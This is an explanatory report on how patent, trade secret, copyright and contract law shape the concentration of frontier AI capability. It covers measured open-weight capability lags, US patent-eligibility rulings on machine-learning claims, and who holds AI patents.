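# How patents, trade secrets and copyright shape the concentration of frontier AI capability

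## What each right protects in an AI system, and how concentration is measured

Intellectual property law gives people and companies legal control over inventions, creative works and confidential information, and so affects who can build the most capable AI models. Frontier AI capability means what the most capable models at a given time can do, and the ability to build them. Concentration means that a few organisations hold this capability. Diffusion means that the capability, or the knowledge behind it, spreads to organisations that did not develop it first. In late 2026 the strongest models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai make the strongest models that anyone may download.

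A developer building such a model starts with data, a very large collection of text, code and images. Engineers choose an architecture, which determines how numbers flow through the model, and write code to implement it. Training runs that code on thousands of specialised chips. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text, and the software measures the error and adjusts the model's numbers slightly to improve the next prediction. The resulting numbers are the weights, and together they determine what the model can do. Further training on good answers and on tasks with checkable results turns the text predictor into a useful assistant. The training recipe is the methods, settings and data choices used in this process, apart from the computing power.

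Users then send prompts to the model and receive outputs. With a closed model, they do this through the developer's app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software connect to the developer's servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run.

### Four legal instruments

A patent is a right to stop others from using an invention, usually until twenty years after the application. The state grants it in return for the inventor publishing how the invention works. It applies even to a rival who developed the same invention independently.

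Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, such as the text of a novel or a program. It applies automatically and does not cover ideas, methods or mathematics. According to *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, a competitor may watch how a program behaves and write its own code to do the same job.

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It does not need to be registered, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret. The law forbids misappropriation, which means acquiring, using or disclosing the secret by improper means or in breach of a duty of confidence. It gives no remedy against someone who discovers the same information independently.

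Contract, the simplest of the four, is an enforceable promise between parties. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, customers accept terms of service, and people who download weights accept a licence. In general, only those who agreed have to comply.

If a rival trying to match a leading model bribes an employee of its developer to copy the weights file, trade secret law applies. If the rival pastes the developer's source code into its own product, copyright applies. If it reads a published paper and rebuilds the method in new code, only a patent can stop it. If it asks the leading model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, the developer will probably rely first on its terms of service.

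So "the model" is not one thing in law. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide whose US chapter comes from the law firm Sidley Austin, goes through an AI system part by part because no single right covers the whole. In the United States the position is roughly this:

| Component | Patent | Copyright | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Unlikely | Individual works, often other people's; a thin right in an original selection | Yes, for private collections |
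| Code | Possible for the method it carries out | Yes, for the text of the code | Yes, while unpublished |
| Architecture | Possible for a specific technical improvement | Not for the design; yes for diagrams and documentation | Yes, while unpublished |
| Training recipe | Possible for a specific technical improvement | Not for the methods; yes for the wording of a description | Yes, while unpublished |
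| Weights | Unlikely | Doubtful | Yes, until release |
| Developer's prompts | Unlikely | Perhaps, if long and original | Yes, while hidden |
| API | Possible for the method behind it | Yes for the code; uncertain for the structure | Only for what users cannot see |
| Outputs | Only with a human inventor | Only with a human author | Weak once customers hold them |

Contract can restrict any of these, against whoever signs. Computing power is missing from the table because a developer simply buys or rents it.

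Trade secrecy covers the most parts of an AI system, but a developer loses that protection for anything it publishes. A patent application requires disclosure. US applicants need not hand over their training data, according to Chambers, but they must describe an invention well enough for others to reproduce it, and a vague "black box" description can cause the claim to fail. A company often has to choose between secrecy and a patent for a given technique, and leading labs have been publishing less.

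### Why copyright in weights is doubtful

The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights*, a commentary on British, European and Indian law, calls the weights the largest single capital investment in building a model and the asset that intellectual property doctrine addresses least.

Copyright in model weights is uncertain in the United States because the law requires a human author. Engineers choose the data and the settings, but an optimisation procedure calculates the weights, and nobody chooses their individual values. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) compares the weights to AI-generated pictures and text. The US Copyright Office holds that much purely machine-made output lacks human authorship, and the same reasoning may defeat a claim to the weights. As of mid-2026, no US decision had squarely established copyright in them.

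Developers may have a claim to copyright in model weights because they make many choices that shape the model, and can, for example, push it towards a particular political viewpoint. A photographer similarly owns a picture without controlling every detail of it. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether developers' choices amount to authorship. It also raises a possibility less favourable to developers: if the weights are a compressed version of the training set, existing copyright in that set, much of which belongs to writers and artists, may extend to the weights.

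European law adds another obstacle to copyright in model weights. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* cites a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that denies originality where technical function dictates the expression, and a weight has only one possible expression, its numerical value. Weights might still qualify for the EU's separate database right, which protects substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents and requires no creativity. However, only companies and individuals based in the EU can hold this right, so on its face it would not cover a developer based in San Francisco or Beijing. The United States has no equivalent right.

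Doubt about whether copyright protects model weights does not matter very much for a closed model, because the file sits on guarded servers and trade secret law covers theft. It matters more for an open-weight model, because release ends the secrecy and leaves the developer relying on the licence. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, classes the weights of Google's Gemma 4 as open for restricted use only. If copyright does not support such a restriction, it rests on contract, which may not bind someone who got the file from a third party. Weak rights in weights therefore help a model spread once its developer has chosen to release it.

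A developer that releases a model's weights can still keep the recipe for building it as a trade secret. None of the sixteen notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with its data recipe. Anyone who downloads such a model can use and adapt its capability, but does not learn how to build the next one.

### Few firms, long lags and high prices

People who call AI "concentrated" may mean that few companies make frontier models. They may mean that everybody else is far behind, as measured by capability lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a follower's. Or they may mean market power, which shows up in prices and market shares.

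The number of companies at the frontier and the lag behind them can change independently. Suppose three companies are at the frontier and everyone else is a year behind. If a fourth company publishes weights that match the best model of three months ago, the lag falls from twelve months to three. Prices for ordinary work will probably drop, but there are still three companies at the frontier. If two of those three then merge, the number at the frontier falls to two while the lag stays at three months.

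The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* describes the market for models as highly oligopolistic, but it also reports that quality-adjusted prices of language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of developers offering the best quality at some price rose from two to eight in about three years. Not all eight are at the frontier of capability, because a cheaper, less capable model counts if nothing better is sold at its price. The brief also notes that data on market shares are hard to find.

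Price does not track lag closely either. In mid-2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested open-weight models on cybersecurity tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model five months older. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, a discount of about 60%, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, a discount of about 98%.

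Legal rights can affect any of the three. A patent that a leader refuses to license could keep the number of frontier firms down, and a data licence that everyone must buy could raise prices without changing who is ahead. The lag is the most useful measure of diffusion and has the best data.

### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI's main yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability. No single benchmark serves for long, because the leading models soon score close to 100% on it. The index borrows a method from school examinations, item response theory, which lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is then

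expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises beyond that point. A statistical fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Because some models were tested on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones on one scale. Epoch AI fixes that scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near 0% or 100% give little information about capability.

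To measure the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The researchers resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted the leading model as not significantly better if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

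That test is generous. When Epoch AI required the open model's own estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. By the formula above, if one model scores 50% on a benchmark with a steep slope of 0.21, a model 8 points higher would score about 84%. With a shallow slope of 0.08, the higher model would score about 65%.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, and the lag was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

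Cyber capability spreads more slowly on Epoch AI's figures. Its cyber index adds 34 security benchmarks to the general pool, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains. In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the closed leaders had already reached 171. They warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. AISI, using its own tasks and simulated networks, found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Part of the difference between the AISI and Epoch AI estimates arises because AISI compared release dates and Epoch AI counted back from October.

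All these figures probably understate the true lag, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their makers tune harder for the public tests. Leading labs also sometimes hold back their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Google, for example, gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October. A lag measured from public release misses those two weeks, and would also miss any longer delay. Followers may have unreleased models too, which would shorten the true lag, but nobody outside the companies can measure either effect.

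Open-weight models are also an imperfect proxy for followers in general, because some companies that trail the leaders are closer than the open-weight lag suggests. In Epoch AI's spring data, Meta's closed model Muse Spark scored 155 when no open-weight model had passed 152.

Computing power alone cannot explain how followers stay so close to the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, though it labels the figure speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released the following January, took about 1% as many and scored slightly higher on the index. Better methods, better data and perhaps distillation must have made up the difference, and all of these are forms of knowledge that the law might keep from followers.

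A legal right can concentrate capability by slowing the spread of knowledge from the leading developers, as trade secret law is meant to do, or by raising the cost of entry, as a duty to pay for training data might. Computing power and capital also concentrate capability. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The OECD puts the 2025 capital spending of the five largest US technology firms at $400 billion. The effect of a patent, trade secret or copyright is whatever it adds to the concentration that computing power and capital already cause.

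## What a patent on a machine-learning method can and cannot stop

A patent binds even people who invent the same thing independently, so a developer with an enforceable patent on something every frontier model needs could in principle decide who else may build frontier models.

An applicant files a description of the invention and a set of claims, which are numbered sentences that define what the applicant wants to control. The patent office normally publishes the application eighteen months after the earliest filing date, although a US applicant who seeks no protection abroad can opt out. If an examiner accepts the claims, the patent takes effect on the day of grant and lasts until twenty years after filing, provided the owner pays the renewal fees. A rival infringes only by doing everything listed in at least one claim, so each extra step in a claim gives rivals another way to avoid infringing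 it.

The 18-month wait before publication and the 20-year term are poorly suited to machine learning. If a leading lab applied for a patent in December 2026, the public could first read the application in June 2028, and any resulting patent would last until December 2046. Open-weight models are only about four months behind the leading models, so followers would probably have matched the lab's model by some other route long before they could read about the method.

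To grant a patent, the examiner must find that the invention is new, that it would not have been obvious to a skilled engineer, and that the description would let such an engineer reproduce it. The invention must also be the kind of thing a patent may cover, and most of the argument about machine-learning patents in the United States concerns this requirement.

### The test for abstract ideas

US law allows patents on processes, machines, manufactured articles and compositions of matter. The Supreme Court has long excluded laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, because patenting them would take basic tools away from everybody. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014), a case about using a computer as an intermediary to ensure that both sides of a financial trade pay, the Court settled on a two-step test.

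A judge first decides whether the claim's focus is an abstract idea. For software, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit (CAFC), which hears patent appeals from the whole country, asks whether the claim concerns a specific improvement in what computers can do or a process that merely uses a computer as a tool. A claim to such an improvement is eligible without further inquiry. Otherwise, the judge's second step is to look for an "inventive concept", something that makes the claim significantly more than the idea itself. Running the idea on an ordinary computer is not enough.

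This test is hard to apply to machine learning because every model is arithmetic and US law treats mathematics as an abstract idea. The outcome depends a good deal on how a judge describes what the claim is about.

### Standard machine learning in a new field

The Federal Circuit first faced the problem in *Recentive v. Fox*, decided in April 2025. Recentive Analytics had sued the broadcaster Fox over four patents on scheduling live events and choosing which television stations show which games. Recentive Analytics' *Corrected Combined Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2025) reproduces the main scheduling claim. In the claimed method, a computer receives facts about a series of events, such as venues, ticket prices and performers' fees, together with a target such as profit. It trains a neural network or a support vector machine (an older kind of model) on past events to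 learn how the facts relate to the target. A user then enters the details of a future tour, and the model produces a schedule, which it updates if a ticket price or some other detail changes.

The claim failed at both steps. Recentive's patents stated that "any suitable machine learning technique" would do, and its lawyers conceded that it had not claimed a better algorithm. Recentive pointed to the repeated training and the live updates, but the judges replied that all machine learning involves these. Doing a human planner's job faster did not help either. At the second step, the judges found nothing in the claim beyond the idea of using machine learning for schedules. They limited the ruling to patents that apply generic machine learning to new data without disclosing any improvement to the models, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility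 for Machine Learning Claims* (2025).

Recentive had a reasonable objection, because the Supreme Court held in 1981 that a process's novelty does not affect whether it is the kind of thing that can be patented. Yet Recentive's claim failed largely because its models were already well known, which sounds like a complaint about novelty. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) similarly thought the second step of the court's analysis looked very much like a test for obviousness. The Federal Circuit nevertheless refused to rehear the case in July 2025, and on 8 December the Supreme Court declined to take it, according to the docket for *Recentive Analytics, Inc., Petitioner v. Fox Corp., et al* (2025).

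Recentive's lawyer said the company had not claimed a better algorithm because that would have been a claim to the mathematics itself, and so would have failed (Crouch, 2025, *“Do it on AI” claims are Abstract Ideas*). This fear had some basis, since in *SAP v. InvestPic* (2018) the Federal Circuit had rejected a claim to improved statistics for investment data because the improvement lay entirely in the mathematics.

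Specifying the training data in more detail does not save a claim of this kind. The patent in *Dental Monitoring SAS v. Align Technology, Inc.*, which the Federal Circuit decided on 7 July 2026, covered a way of checking how well a clear dental aligner fits. More than a week into treatment, someone photographs the patient's teeth with a cellphone. A neural network trained on over 1,000 pictures of aligners, each labelled with the gap between tooth and aligner, then estimates the gap in the new photograph. Dental Monitoring said that Align's Invisalign software did the same.

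The judges considered the thousand pictures irrelevant, since every model learns from some particular set of data. The network was generic, because the patents listed existing networks that could be used, including some by Google and Microsoft. Dental Monitoring also argued that its network measured the fit more precisely than anyone had before, but the Federal Circuit answered that the claim did not require more precision than an orthodontist already achieves. A claim that did require it might have had a better chance. The decision is nonprecedential, so it does not bind later panels of judges, but it followed *Recentive* closely.

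### A better way to train

In January 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, filed a US application for a quite different sort of claim. A neural network that learns a new task tends to lose its skill at earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind's method estimates how much each of the network's weights matters to the first task, and then discourages changes to the important ones while the network learns the second. In the version that DeepMind's researchers published, called elastic weight consolidation, training minimises

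total error = error on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the first task, θᵢ is its current value, and Fᵢ is its estimated importance. λ sets how strongly the method protects old skills. With λ at 1, moving a weight of importance 10 by half a unit adds 1.25 to the total error, while moving a weight of importance 0.1 by the same amount adds 0.0125. The network therefore does most of its new learning in weights that the first task hardly uses.

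DeepMind's claim is somewhat wider than the formula. It covers any penalty that depends on importance scores, if those scores come from an approximate probability distribution over the weights' possible values.

In March 2025 a board of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) rejected DeepMind's claim as obvious and added, on its own initiative, that the claim was an abstract idea and so ineligible for a patent. In September a review panel that included the office's director, John Squires, overturned the abstract-idea finding in *Ex parte Desjardins* (2025). The panel accepted that the claim contained mathematics, but found that the claim as a whole improved how the model itself works, since one stored model could take on new tasks and keep its old skills. Squires warned that shutting AI inventions out of the patent system altogether "jeopardizes America's leadership" in the field. DeepMind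 still did not get a patent, because the panel left the obviousness rejection in place.

Unlike Recentive's claim, DeepMind's changes the training procedure itself, whatever the tasks are. Recentive added nothing to the training, which would be the same if its scheduling patent dealt with crop prices instead of concerts.

The patent office made *Desjardins* binding on its examiners in November 2025. A month later, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) added it to the manual that examiners follow. Examiners must check that the application describes a technical improvement in enough detail for a specialist to recognise it, and that the claim includes the steps that produce that improvement. Merely asserting that the invention is better is not enough. Kim, a deputy commissioner, said that none of this was new practice. Applicants can also submit a sworn declaration about how a specialist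 would understand the invention, and *Patent Eligibility Bulletin* (Glass and Keane, 2026) reports that the office encouraged this again in April 2026.

Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* takes the optimistic view that specific improvements to AI systems are now firmly eligible for patents. Glass and Keane see a permissive patent office and a strict court, whereas Mayer Brown thinks the two apply much the same test and were considering different claims. Mayer Brown's reading seems right for the claims in *Recentive* and *Desjardins*. But a patent office decision does not bind a court, so a company sued over DeepMind's method could still argue that the method is ineligible.

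Rulings since then have mostly gone against patent owners. In February 2026 the Federal Circuit found a machine-learning patent asserted against Amazon to be abstract (Mealey's, *Federal Circuit Finds Another AI Patent Directed At Abstract Concepts*, 2026). In September it threw out claims on calculating profitability that a lower court had upheld (Esfandiari, *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*, 2026). There are exceptions outside machine learning, such as a July decision that revived part of another suit against Amazon (Esfandiari, *CAFC Partially Reverses Ineligibility Ruling on Digital Picture Frame Patents*, 2026). The Supreme Court shows little interest in intervening, and on 16 November it turned away two more petitions about computer-related inventions (Brachmann, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*, 2026).

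Congress could change the test by passing the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, as Osenga (2026) urges in *The Supreme Court Broke Patent Eligibility*. The bill would replace the judges' exclusions with a short list in the statute. The Senate Judiciary Committee had it on its agenda in July 2026.

The European Patent Office counts a mathematical method toward patentability only to the extent that it serves a technical purpose or is designed for a particular kind of hardware. A network that detects irregular heartbeats can qualify, but one that sorts documents by their content usually cannot. Under this rule, a general improvement to training could be harder to patent in Europe than at the USPTO.

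### Detecting a rival's method

Patents can concentrate frontier AI only if four conditions hold together. Developers must be able to patent the methods that matter, be able to tell when a rival is using them, and be willing to sue. The rival must also have no other way to get the same result.

The cases above only partly support the first of these. Applying known techniques to a new field mostly cannot be patented. The USPTO can grant patents on specific improvements to training or architecture, though there is some doubt about whether those patents would survive in court.

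Detecting infringement is a bigger obstacle. Suppose DeepMind did obtain its patent and suspected a competitor of using the method. From outside, it would see a model that had learned new tasks and kept its old skills. The competitor might have used the penalty, but it might equally have mixed old examples into the new training data, frozen part of the network, or trained on everything at once, and the model's outputs would not show which. In the United States, a patent owner can demand a rival's internal records only after filing a complaint with enough facts to make infringement plausible. DeepMind would have few such facts unless a departing employee or a careless technical report supplied them.

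Anyone can inspect the architecture of an open-weight model, because users need it to run the model, and some developers also publish much of their training recipe. This makes open-weight developers easier to sue than closed labs using the same method. Patent risk is therefore greatest for the companies that do most to spread capability, which gives them a reason to publish less.

Infringement is much easier to detect when a patent covers an application. Align advertises its software to dentists, and Fox's schedules are on television. But the Federal Circuit keeps striking down claims of this kind, and Lerner, Ozdamar and colleagues (2025), in *Federal Circuit Opinion on Patent Eligibility of Machine Learning Applications*, expected *Recentive* to push some companies towards trade secrecy instead of patents.

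A US patent on a training method also covers only training done in the United States, so a company that trains its model in Hangzhou does not infringe it by doing so. US law lets patent owners act against imports of goods made by a patented process, but in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) the Federal Circuit limited that rule to physical goods, not information. A file of weights looks much more like information, so the owner would need to enforce a Chinese patent in a Chinese court.

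### Google's patents and the risk of a countersuit

A patent owner may prefer not to sue even with a good patent and clear evidence of infringement. Google is the obvious test case because it holds patents on two of the best-known methods in machine learning.

Google holds patents on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It filed its first application in May 2017, a few weeks before its researchers published the paper that introduced the design. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017) presented the design to a wider public on the company's blog in August. Google received the patent in October 2019, and it should last until about 2038. It covers a network with two halves, an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Models in the GPT family have only a decoder, but Google later obtained a separate patent on that arrangement.

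The other is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units in a network at each training step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto described it publicly in July 2012. The patent application dates from that December, within the year that US law gives inventors to file after they publish, and Google received the patent in 2016.

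Neither patent has kept rivals out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot have all built their businesses on the Transformer. Google may have privately asked some of them for payment, since patent licences are often confidential. It also released its original Transformer code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants anyone using that code a free licence to the patents the code would otherwise infringe. Users lose that patent licence if they sue, alleging that the code infringes a patent of their own. The licence does not cover a Transformer written from scratch.

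The Apache clause works on the same principle as defensive patenting, in which a company collects patents mainly to retaliate if sued. A frontier lab that sued another would probably face a countersuit over one of its own methods. Each side would then have to open its training records to the other's lawyers and experts, which is unattractive to companies that guard their training methods so closely.

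OpenAI has publicly pledged to use its patents only defensively. The pledge does not protect anyone who threatens OpenAI with a claim or harms the company or its users, and OpenAI would presumably be the first to judge what counts as harm.

Fear of a countersuit does not always prevent a patent suit. Apple sued Samsung over smartphones in 2011, Samsung sued back, and the two fought for seven years. A jury eventually awarded Apple $539 million, and Samsung continued to sell phones.

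The threat of a countersuit does not work against a company that owns patents but makes nothing, because it has no products to countersue over. Such companies generally want money. Since *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), US courts no longer ban infringing products automatically, and a patent owner with no product of its own will usually get damages instead. Damages raise a developer's costs without shutting anyone out, and the largest developers can bear those costs most easily.

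### Substitutes and expired ideas

Patented methods often have substitutes, and many basic methods are not under anyone's control. Backpropagation, which works out how each weight contributed to an error, was in print by 1986, so any patent from that time expired long ago. The Adam optimiser, a popular rule for adjusting the weights, became public in December 2014, so nobody can now patent it unless they applied by the end of 2015 at the latest. Dropout is still under patent, but developers of large language models often leave it out, since overfitting matters less when there is so much text to learn from. DeepMind's importance scores have the alternatives described above.

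The Transformer is harder to avoid. State-space models such as Mamba, published in 2023, process text without the Transformer's central mechanism, and some companies sell hybrids of the two. But the strongest models whose designs are public still rely on that mechanism, at least in part. The argument that patents concentrate frontier capability comes closest to working here, because Google holds patents on a method that nearly everyone uses, that is visible in any open-weight model, and that has no equally good replacement yet. However, Google has not tried to use those patents to exclude its competitors.

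That could change before 2038. A company that stopped building models would have much less to fear from a countersuit, and one that went bankrupt might sell its patents to the highest bidder. Google is in neither position, and it remains open to countersuits as long as it sells Transformer-based products.

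## Who holds AI patents, and whether they match frontier capability

Google is unusual in both owning important AI patents and building one of the strongest models. Its closest rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, own few patents, and most of the largest owners of AI patents build no frontier model.

Patent offices worldwide granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. China accounted for 74.2% of them and the United States for 12.1%, down from 42.8% in 2015. But US patents seem to have more influence on later inventors. Researchers often use forward citations, which are references to a patent in later patents, as a rough sign of influence. Stanford HAI credits the United States with 52% of forward citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and China with 30%.

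Generative AI accounts for a small but fast-growing share of AI patents. WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025* (2026) reports 37,808 generative AI inventions in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Most came from China, followed by the United States and Japan. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank owned the most, followed by Tencent, the insurer Ping An, Baidu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Google came seventh, Microsoft ninth and IBM tenth. Large language models overtook generative adversarial networks, an older technique for making images, as the most common type of model in these patents.

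### Why the totals disagree

*AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), a release from IFI CLAIMS, which sells patent data, counts 107,279 AI patents granted worldwide in 2025, fewer than Stanford HAI counted for 2024. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counts 183,302 granted in China alone in 2023, while Stanford HAI's figures imply about 121,000 worldwide that year.

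The main reason is that there is no agreed definition of an AI patent. A patent on a camera that recognises faces might count as AI, photography or both. IFI CLAIMS puts generative AI at 16% of AI patents and WIPO puts it at 8.7%, according to Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026).

Analysts also differ in whether they count applications, grants or families. A patent family groups the filings for one invention, so a company that patents a single method in the United States, Japan and Germany has three grants but one family. WIPO counts published families, whether or not any office has granted a patent. *Priority patent families granted in artificial intelligence* (2026), from the US government statistics agency NCSES, counts each family once, in the year of its first grant, and assigns it to the place where its inventors were. Fang and colleagues assign patents to the office that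 granted them, so a US patent owned by Samsung counts as American.

### How Fang and colleagues compared the two countries

Fang and colleagues found that the US patent office's software for identifying AI patents works badly. They built a replacement from PatentSBERTa, a language model trained on patent texts. The office's researchers had already labelled some patents by hand as AI or not AI in eight subfields, such as vision, speech and machine learning. Fang and colleagues trained their model on 80% of these examples and tested it on the rest, leaving out the subfield of evolutionary computation because it had too few examples.

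If a set of patents with a mix like the test set's contained 1,000 AI patents, the office's software would find 375 of them and wrongly flag about 550 others. The new model would find 913 and wrongly flag about 28. Nobody hand-labelled the Chinese patents, so the check on those was indirect. The Chinese patents that the model classed as AI cited US AI patents far more than other Chinese patents did, and used similar vocabulary.

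The model uses a broad definition of AI. It classifies about a fifth of all patents granted in 2023 as AI, and Canon, best known for cameras and printers, ranks third among owners of US AI patents. These totals therefore provide little information about language models in particular.

China passed the United States in annual AI patent grants in 2020. In 2023 it granted 183,302 AI patents, 3.8 times the US total of 48,197. But it also granted 3.9 times as many patents overall. AI made up 20.5% of Chinese patents and 21.2% of American ones, so China's lead in AI patents reflects its lead in patents generally.

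IBM and Microsoft hold the most US AI patents, followed by Canon, Google and Samsung. In China, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei lead, but State Grid, the state-owned electricity company, comes fourth, and five universities are in the top ten. The share of new US AI patents going to the top 1% of owners peaked at just over half in the mid-2010s. The share of the ten largest owners has slipped since about 2016, as more companies have joined the leading group.

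Fang and colleagues estimated what patents are worth from share prices. They took the movement in a listed company's share price around the date each patent was granted, removed the part that reflected the wider market, and converted the rest into money. AI patents were worth more on average than other patents in every subfield and in both countries. This is decent evidence that subsidies alone do not explain China's AI patents. Some of the premium may come from company size, however, because the same percentage rise in share price is worth more money at a bigger company.

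The method also doesn't cover owners without a share price, which in the study period included OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Stanford SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents, but Still Learns More from America*, a summary of the study, extends the premium to Chinese universities, even though they have no share price either.

For universities and state-owned companies, Fang and colleagues looked at citations instead. Chinese private firms' citations give scores of 0.212 for universities and research institutes, 0.321 for state-owned companies and 0.467 for other private firms. The scores add up to one and already allow for how many patents each group holds, so a firm that cited at random would score 0.333 for each group. Chinese private firms therefore cite the state sector less than chance would predict. Fang and colleagues argue that these firms build more on patents from the first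 two groups than on patents from other private firms, but their comparison is misleading because it sets the combined score of two groups (0.533) against the score of one. Random citation would give the two groups a combined score of 0.667.

The study's best-known finding is that Chinese AI inventors rely on American work more than the reverse. The measure for Chinese patents is

relative propensity = (citations to US patents / number of US patents) / (citations to Chinese patents / number of Chinese patents)

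Suppose Chinese AI patents in one year make 2,000 citations to a stock of 4 million US patents and 6,000 citations to a stock of 6 million Chinese ones. The propensity is 0.5, so a US patent is half as likely to be cited as a Chinese one. Dividing by the stocks adjusts for the rapid growth in China's.

Chinese AI patents cite US patents more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while US AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than other US patents do. Citations in both directions have been rising since about 2005, so Fang and colleagues, whose data stop in 2023, see no sign that the two countries' AI research is separating.

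Stanford HAI reports the opposite imbalance, with US patents often citing Chinese ones and Chinese patents citing US ones much less. The results probably differ because Stanford HAI uses shares of all citations, without adjusting for the number of patents available to cite. US applicants must also tell the patent office about relevant earlier work they know of, so US patents tend to cite more overall.

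### What OpenAI and Anthropic own

PatentVest read all of OpenAI's patents for *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) and found 69 patent families in July 2026. OpenAI had filed 49 itself, none before mid-2022. Another 16 came from Rain Neuromorphics, a chip start-up, and four from Rockset, a database company.

Most of the 49 patents describe products. Several cover Operator, OpenAI's agent for using a computer. They describe a nearly invisible window over the user's programs that sends a screenshot to the model and turns the model's reply into a click on the program underneath. Others cover editing text in ChatGPT, making video and remembering facts about a user. One covers reusing the results of repeated prompts, and its claims include the 50% discount that OpenAI gives customers when it reuses those results.

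PatentVest concludes that OpenAI has no patent on a model's architecture, its main training recipe or the methods for making it behave well. That seems slightly too strong, because its own table puts six filings under training, scaling and safety. One of the computer-use patents also covers a training method in which a small model learns from hand-labelled screen recordings to guess which keys and clicks a person used. That model then labels a huge amount of internet video, and a second model learns from those labels to operate software. Still, reading the whole portfolio would not teach anyone how to train OpenAI's best language model.

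PatentVest worked mainly from the descriptions in the patents, which are usually broader than the claims a court would enforce. Most of what OpenAI filed after early 2025 was also still secret.

Anthropic owns even fewer patents. PatentVest counts about 17 families, nearly all bought from others, including some that were originally IBM's. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* counts 61 patents as of September 2025, and the patent research firm GreyB counts 39. These figures are probably higher because they count individual patents rather than families. PatentVest credits Anthropic with inventing one family itself, on an agent that uses software as a person would. Even that invention may not have originated at Anthropic, since The Best Practice's *The Secret Behind Anthropic's Agentic AI Patent (Claude + Adept + Amazon)* traces its background to Adept, another start-up.

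The two companies' choice of what to patent fits the difficulty of detecting when a rival uses a patented training method.

### Patent owners and model developers

Stanford HAI ranks organisations by how many "notable" models they released in 2025. It uses Epoch AI's list of models that advanced the state of the art, were highly cited or were historically important. The table compares that ranking with IFI CLAIMS's count of US AI patent applications in the same year.

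| Company | Notable models | US AI patent applications |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 27 |
| Google | 12 | 671 |
| Alibaba | 11 | 4 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 7 |
| xAI | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 0 |
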